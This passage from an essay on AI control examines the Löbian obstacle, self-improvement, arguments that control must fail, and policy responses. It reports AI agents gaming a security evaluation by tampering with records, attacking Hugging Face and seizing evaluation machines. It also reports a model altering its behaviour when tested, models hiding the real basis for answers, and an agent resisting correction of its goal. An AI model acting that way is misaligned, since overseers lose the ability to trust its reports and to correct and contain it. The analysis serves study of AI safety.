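2. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together gives a proof of φ.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", so it now proves "if T proves L, then φ". That is L, so T proves L.
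5. By step 2, T proves φ.

If T contained the missing step for every claim about actions, it would prove that every action, including setting off every bomb in the world, is at least as good as doing nothing. But if the agent uses only the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), it cannot take the missing step and must reject even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

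The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy, so it does not come from a capability gap. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, however, an agent that models its successor's decisions naively can rule out a bad decision only if the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent.

Unlike the agent, a human overseer can believe, as mathematicians do, that ZFC is consistent although ZFC cannot prove it. If she keeps the proof checker on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter, the agent never has to justify the checker. But she then has to protect that machine forever, and the agent has to submit every rewrite of itself for her approval.

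### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusted its successors completely could also put things off forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe one that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent restricted to ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones.

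The simplest partial solution is a sequence of theories. T<sub>0</sub> is ZFC, T<sub>1</sub> adds the principle that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> adds the same principle about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>. After seven rewrites, its descendant uses ZFC and cannot approve another successor.

Fallenstein found a better solution in 2013, an endless sequence of true theories in which each one proves that the next is reliable about claims that a checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent could use the sequence to justify an endless series of rewrites. "Someone will press the button eventually" is not a claim of this kind, because no finite wait could show it to be false, so the argument for waiting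 fails.

An overseer would want a system to pass limits on its behaviour to its successors, and here such a limit holds through any number of rewrites. But the result assumes that the agent has an exact mathematical description of its environment, which Fallenstein and Soares admit is unrealistic. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post written after a workshop at MIRI, lists further tests that such agents fail. In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it down and finds the note a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. In another test, most agents with a strict safety rule want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. Agents that use an endless sequence of theories avoid this only by rewriting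 themselves every time they examine their own code.

In a third test, an agent sees a copy of itself take an action and would save time by doing the same without repeating the safety check. One commenter thought agents should fail this test. If a powerful liar told an agent that passes that it was about to take some action, the agent would infer that it must have proved the action safe and would then take it, whatever it was, even though no version of the agent had checked it.

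### Probability instead of proof

People trust their future selves without proof, and AI systems do not act on proofs either. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. In a forum debate, a defender of the research replied that ordinary reasoning is too unreliable for a mind that modifies itself a billion times. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, such a mind could accept only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of disaster from each change.

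Löb's theorem does not apply directly to an agent that assigns probabilities, but a probabilistic logic that Christiano and others proposed in 2013 allows the same endless procrastination. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a more successful method, logical induction. Their algorithm sets its probabilities for mathematical claims like prices in a market, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its mistakes at limited risk. The algorithm comes to trust its later judgements, so if it learns that it will later assign a claim a probability of at least 90 per cent, it should assign the claim a probability of about 90 per cent or more now. However, this holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it applies to the algorithm's beliefs, not to an agent's actions.

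In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other given the chance. They first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan for every situation at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if outcomes depend only on how it behaves, and not on how it thinks. But this agent has already made all its choices, so it never has to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

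An agent that makes its decisions one at a time can earn less than it could by settling them together. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 80 per cent sure that it will choose red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would do better to rewrite itself to choose green both times and get $10.

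Demski and colleagues prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself if such traps never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then try the weaker assumption that the agent expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could fix now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, calculates that any error in this expectation carries over to the result without growing. For lasting trust, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

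Even under a perfect theorem of this kind, an agent would preserve its original goal, including any mistakes in it. An agent with a sign error in its goal would pass the error on to every successor and resist a programmer who tried to correct it. Demski and colleagues therefore also want theorems about when people can trust an AI, and about when an AI would trust people enough to let them change it. They say the theory is still far from giving much practical advice.

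Two 2026 papers apply computability theory to self-improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no program can certify, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. Gumbau Mezquita says that no algorithm can certify either an AI that rewrites itself without limit or any adequate verifier for it. A system can again avoid the problem by making only certified changes.

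*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that full certification of a successor is impossible and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period. That is a sensible engineering target, but the table of yearly risks applies again, because small errors have to keep shrinking from one successor to the next if control is to last.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

Gans points out that an AI that builds a stronger successor has a control problem too. He treats control as a version of economists' principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another with different goals.

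An AI might find it easier to control its successor than people find it to control an AI. In Gans's account, people have a control problem because they cannot describe what they want and program it into a machine. An AI whose goal is written in code could copy that goal into its successor. The two would then have the same interests, so the first of Gans's three conditions for a control problem would not hold. But a trained neural network has no separate piece of code that contains its goal, so it might be no better than people at programming its goal into a successor.

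If a superintelligence improves itself repeatedly while pursuing one fixed goal, as some people expect, then at each step a weaker agent must bind a stronger one to its wishes. Yampolskiy considers this impossible. If he is right, a careful AI would stop improving itself, and a careless one would lose its original goal. Neither outcome makes people safe, since a careless AI could do serious damage with whatever goal it ended up with. If the AI can bind its successor, then a weaker agent can sometimes control a stronger one, though perhaps only when it can write the stronger one's goal.

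Yudkowsky's 2006 message on cumulative failure also set out what a proof of impossibility would have to show. It would have to establish one of two things:

- an AI cannot modify itself or move to new hardware while keeping its decision system knowably stable, with a low total chance of failure over many rounds;
- nobody can reliably tie that decision system to the results its programmers intended, as the AI's picture of the world changes.

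An old example illustrates the second condition. A machine built in 1780 to keep a house supplied with caloric, the fluid that chemists then thought heat was made of, would have had to decide what its goal meant once physicists discarded the idea.

Neither Löb's theorem nor undecidability proves the first claim. Löb's theorem blocks only one way of gaining trust, and Fallenstein's sequence gets around part of that obstacle. Undecidability is not enough because a single stable design would refute the claim.

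### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, tries to show that control must fail whatever goal the AI starts with. Ellen has set out his argument for a wider audience. Most of the theory of tiling treats an AI as one agent that decides what to keep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a real agent consists of parts, which can change and can work at cross purposes. Landry and Ellen start from those parts. Their argument has four premises:

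1. A self-sufficient AI is a population of parts, both code and hardware, that produces its own replacements and keeps changing as it learns.
2. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help them last and multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
3. The conditions that suit these parts kill people. Factories need extreme heat and toxic chemicals to make computer chips, and the finished chips run best in the cold, with little oxygen or water around.
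4. No control mechanism can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the drift.

They conclude that the machinery will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if no machine has that goal. Feathers began as simple filaments that had nothing to do with flight, and evolution adapted them for flight without any animal planning it. In a closer parallel, bacteria with no goals began to fill the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, which was poisonous to much of the life around them.

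In a forum discussion with Ellen, one critic asked why machines would need the Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that a population of machines would have no central authority to make them all leave, and that those that stayed would be enough to end civilisation. The critic also asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not teach machines to keep off the Earth. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and evolved to listen to them, while self-sufficient machines would need nothing from people.

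The critic's best example was the cow in India, which most Hindus have refused to eat for many centuries, although beef is nutritious and people are much cleverer than cows. A cleverer species can therefore restrain itself for a long time despite an incentive not to. Another participant suggested an economic reason for the custom, which is that a family without land can keep a cow by letting it graze on other people's land. This weakens the example, because the custom may have lasted only as long as it was profitable. Ellen objected to arguing from human societies at all.

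The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The critic pointed out that alignment research aims to design into machines what evolution gave to children, and that machines might resist harmful incentives so reliably that nobody would expect a failure even over geological time. Selection requires inherited variation, and machines can copy code far more accurately than cells copy genes. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted copy goes undetected about once in 10<sup>77</sup> times. But the parts in Landry and Ellen's argument also change by learning, and a checksum can't be used to distinguish useful lessons from harmful ones. Ellen says the real question is whether engineers can build in lasting constraints before the machinery becomes self-sufficient.

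A participant in another discussion with Ellen suggested that powerful AIs might protect people out of self-interest. An AI that expects to exist for a very long time cannot know whether it will always be among the strongest, so it has a reason to support rights for every individual, however weak. People would benefit from these rights without controlling anything. Ellen thinks that machines would look after their own physical needs first, and that people would be dead before the machines began to care for them.

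The critic took this as an argument that control is unwise or unachievable in practice, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is fair, but a claim about what is practical needs evidence of how fast the drift would happen and how well engineers could correct it, and the argument includes neither.

The argument is also still informal. Ellen lists impossibility theorems among the aims of this research and supplies definitions for them. He defines control as one system's power to bring another into a set of states that the first one wants. Under his definition, a general AI has an unavoidable capacity to modify itself, and it is undecidable whether its developers have fully determined what it intends. A theorem using this definition would not cover a very capable system whose builders had prevented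 it from modifying itself. The theorem would also have to show that the yearly risks add up to infinity under every possible method of correction, which the four premises do not imply.

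## What is decided in the absence of a proof

Ellen would restrict AI whether lasting control is impossible in principle or only in practice. Other people want anything from a worldwide ban to ordinary regulation, and many of their reasons would still hold whether lasting control were proved possible or impossible.

### Prohibition until control is shown

Yampolskiy claims that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists, but his recommendations are milder. He asks people to consider "limited moratoriums" and partial bans on some kinds of AI, and he wants more money for safety research. He also suggests replacing one general system with a collection of powerful but narrow ones, each of which would be easier to control. A hospital might use one to read scans and another to design drugs, and leave the general thinking to its doctors. But he admits that the narrow systems might act like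 a general one when they work together, and the control problem would then return.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the total later passed 133,000.

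Neither condition requires a proof. Scientists could reach a consensus based on experiments, or fail to reach one despite a valid proof because they doubted its assumptions. A proof would not guarantee public support either, since people may not want a superintelligence even if they could control it.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, called for an international treaty in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that no technical solution for controlling a superintelligence is in sight, and that finding one would not be enough, because a company or country could still build a superintelligence without using it. This is his best argument, because it would hold even if someone proved that a safe design exists.

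Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, and satellites can see the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and export controls. He concedes that rivalry with China makes a treaty difficult. He also expects better chips and algorithms to reduce the resources needed to build a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, until nobody could detect the work. If the chance of a violation stayed the same every year, a permanent ban would almost certainly be broken eventually, just as permanent control would almost certainly fail if it had a constant yearly chance of failure.

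His comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly encouraging. As he says, nobody has used one in a conflict since 1945, but nine countries now have them, and his treaty would have to prevent countries from even building superintelligence.

### Slowing down

Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, gave the three public Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, speaking only for himself. In the first, which Christiano and Wiblin published, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person fighting the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". He hopes people will be more careful, but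 thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Christiano has no quantitative model behind these odds and says any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Those figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. He therefore expected the yearly risk to rise, whereas lasting control requires it to fall.

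His second lecture was about the speed of AI progress. On a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. He had also raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds in two months, though he had little confidence in the data. Much of the best evidence belongs to the companies. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

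Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, so that they and governments can prepare to stop later. In an interview described in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he argues that AI companies' security is too weak to protect a very powerful system from thieves. If a company built one and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone else might steal and use it. On this view, a company needs good security before it can safely delay a release.

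The main objection to slowing down is that a country or company that does so may fall behind others that don't. Christiano acknowledges this, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). His argument requires only that developers might build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, not that control is impossible, as Yampolskiy claims.

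### Control as open research

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls controlling powerful systems that may resist control a "particularly challenging frontier". It warns that existing oversight methods might not scale to superhuman systems, and cites Ashby's law as a reason to think that a controller needs at least as much expressivity as the system it controls. This claim overstates the law, since a ferry pilot who only wants to avoid the rocks may need far fewer responses than the river has currents.

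Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document after a second meeting in May 2026. They kept the warning about superhuman systems and added that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, although nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. They also give the strongest objection to relying on this research, which is that better oversight methods could help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor, much as better brakes allowed railways to run faster trains.

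Someone can support this research and still oppose continued development. Tegmark, for example, helped plan both Singapore documents, and his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, issued the call for a prohibition.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have worked on the theory of debate and interactive proofs. Irving, its former chief scientist, told Reed (2026) in June that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. His new non-profit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected lines of research at once.

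Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is looking for a theoretical backup in case current methods fail completely. One of its ideas is to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its structure, without requiring a proof. Suppose a network does something disastrous only when two internal signals occur together, and each occurs on one input in a thousand. If the signals are independent, they should coincide about once in a million inputs. An overseer who tested 10,000 inputs would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but would still learn of the danger from the estimate.

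In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called the assumption behind such estimates the presumption of independence. The assumption can be badly wrong if the two signals have a common cause, so an overseer has to revise the estimate when someone finds one. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano put ARC's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than 50. Those odds may justify the research, but they would be a poor reason to build a superintelligence before the research succeeds.

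### Control for a limited time

Overseers may need control only until someone finds a better way to keep people safe. That is a far easier target than indefinite control. A yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 would keep the total risk over 20 years below 1 per cent, and the yearly risk would not have to fall over time.

If they don't know when a better method will arrive, the outcome depends on a race. Let r be the yearly chance that control fails and q the yearly chance that someone finds the method. If both stay constant, the chance that the method comes first is

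q(1 − r) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))

If the risk of failure is 1 per cent a year and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a year, the chance that the discovery comes first is about 91 per cent. If the chance of discovery is only 1 per cent a year, this falls to about 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the discovery ends the danger. If it only provides better safeguards, which people will later have to replace, another discovery will have to come before a failure.

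One way to end the race would be to build a system that shares people's aims and so would protect them without being controlled. Hinton hopes a machine with maternal instincts would do this. But people could not correct the system if they got its aims slightly wrong. Yampolskiy therefore wants any decision to put AI in charge to come with an "undo" button. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that the AI must at some point be "set irrevocably in motion". An undo button would bring back the original problem, because a weaker party would again need the power to stop a stronger one.

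### Authority over people who cannot follow it

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers a compromise between keeping control and giving it up. People give a superintelligence authority over one limited matter, such as monitoring a treaty. They keep the legal power to suspend or dissolve its role, and they have to renew its mandate regularly. The paper assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. This AI governs people rather than working for them, but in both cases the weaker party has to enforce limits on the stronger.

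The paper judges this arrangement by six requirements and finds that it fails four because of the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Several AIs could check each other, so that one failure would not bring down the whole system, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. The other two are harder to fix. Political theorists usually require that citizens can understand the reasons for a decision and effectively contest it, and it is unclear what either would mean if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning.

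The paper's comparison with central banks is its most useful point for a theory of control. Legislators may not see all of a bank's reasoning, but they can question its leaders and later replace them, so the other checks can still work when one is weak. With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on people being able to judge its performance, and they would fail together if people could not. Adding more human safeguards may therefore reduce the risk much less than one would calculate by treating them as independent.

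One could object that the result is circular, because the requirements assume that people can understand those who govern them, and the paper defines the AI as something people cannot understand. The paper replies that its framework gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, for example, while software that helps judges sentence criminals has trouble with legitimacy. The framework therefore doesn't condemn every institution, but its conclusion about superintelligence still follows largely from how the paper defines superintelligence.

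The paper leaves open whether a superintelligence might accept correction voluntarily because it needed people's trust to govern well. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone in that way.

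### Evidence short of proof

Regulators let aeroplanes fly without a proof that they will never crash. Some researchers want developers to justify AI systems in a similar way, with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Yampolskiy himself ends his article by quoting the view that, without a tight logical proof, probabilistic assurance "may be the realistic route". Even a proof about a real system would need evidence that its assumptions were true.

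It is difficult to get enough evidence from testing when failures must be very rare. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could establish such a low rate for software by testing it, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers therefore also rely on arguments about the design, for example that two separate parts will rarely fail at once.

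Testing is even less reliable if the system behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the test results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods cannot provide strong quantitative assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave.

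Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched in 2025 what a safety case based on debate might look like. It concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The case rests on four claims:

- training has made the AI good at debate;
- an AI that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- it will not become much less honest while in use;
- its work can tolerate some errors.

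The theorems about debate support only the second claim, and only under their own assumptions. The fourth claim limits the case to work where an occasional lie would not be disastrous. Such a case might justify using one system for one job, but developers would have to make a new case for a more capable system or a more dangerous job.

Accidents are also evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get better scores. They tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or try to take over completely. He told reporters that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms". These events show that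 particular safeguards failed and that agents can exceed their authority just to get a better score, which is a good reason to expect more failures if developers keep using similar methods. But the failure of one design cannot prove that every possible design must fail, and people could contain these agents without being able to contain a superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many other recent AI incidents, which suggests that those incidents are better evidence about developers' practices than about the limits of control.

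### Is the premise mistaken?

A July 2026 reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, rejects the idea that AI is about to become a superintelligence that people cannot control. The author argues that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity, that machines cannot improve themselves without limit, and that they will not develop goals of their own.

The first point is a fair criticism of treating intelligence as a single scale. It is also a problem for a treaty, which would have to define what it forbids. But the theorems about control do not depend on such a scale, and a system could be dangerously better than people at hacking without being better at everything.

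The author supports the second point by observing that nearly all processes eventually reach a steady state. Christiano agrees that AI cannot keep advancing at its present pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years and thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. The prospects for control depend on how capable AI will be when progress levels off, and the observation about steady states does not establish that.

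On the third point, the author thinks modern AI is easier to understand than older software because users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. That reasoning is often useful, but it does not always show how the model reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues describe models that took an answer from a hint they were not supposed to use, then presented a logical argument as their reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also caused trouble without a new goal of their own, since they were trying to score well on a test.

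The author's best argument is that a ban would give up AI's potential benefits. An AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might also help scientists develop a vaccine against it, and AI might help people deal with asteroids or climate change. This is a serious objection to stopping all AI research, but a weaker objection to banning only superintelligence, because narrower systems might provide many of the same benefits.

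The author doesn't want to leave companies unregulated either, and proposes that independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Those experts would still have to decide how much evidence of control to require before approving a system.
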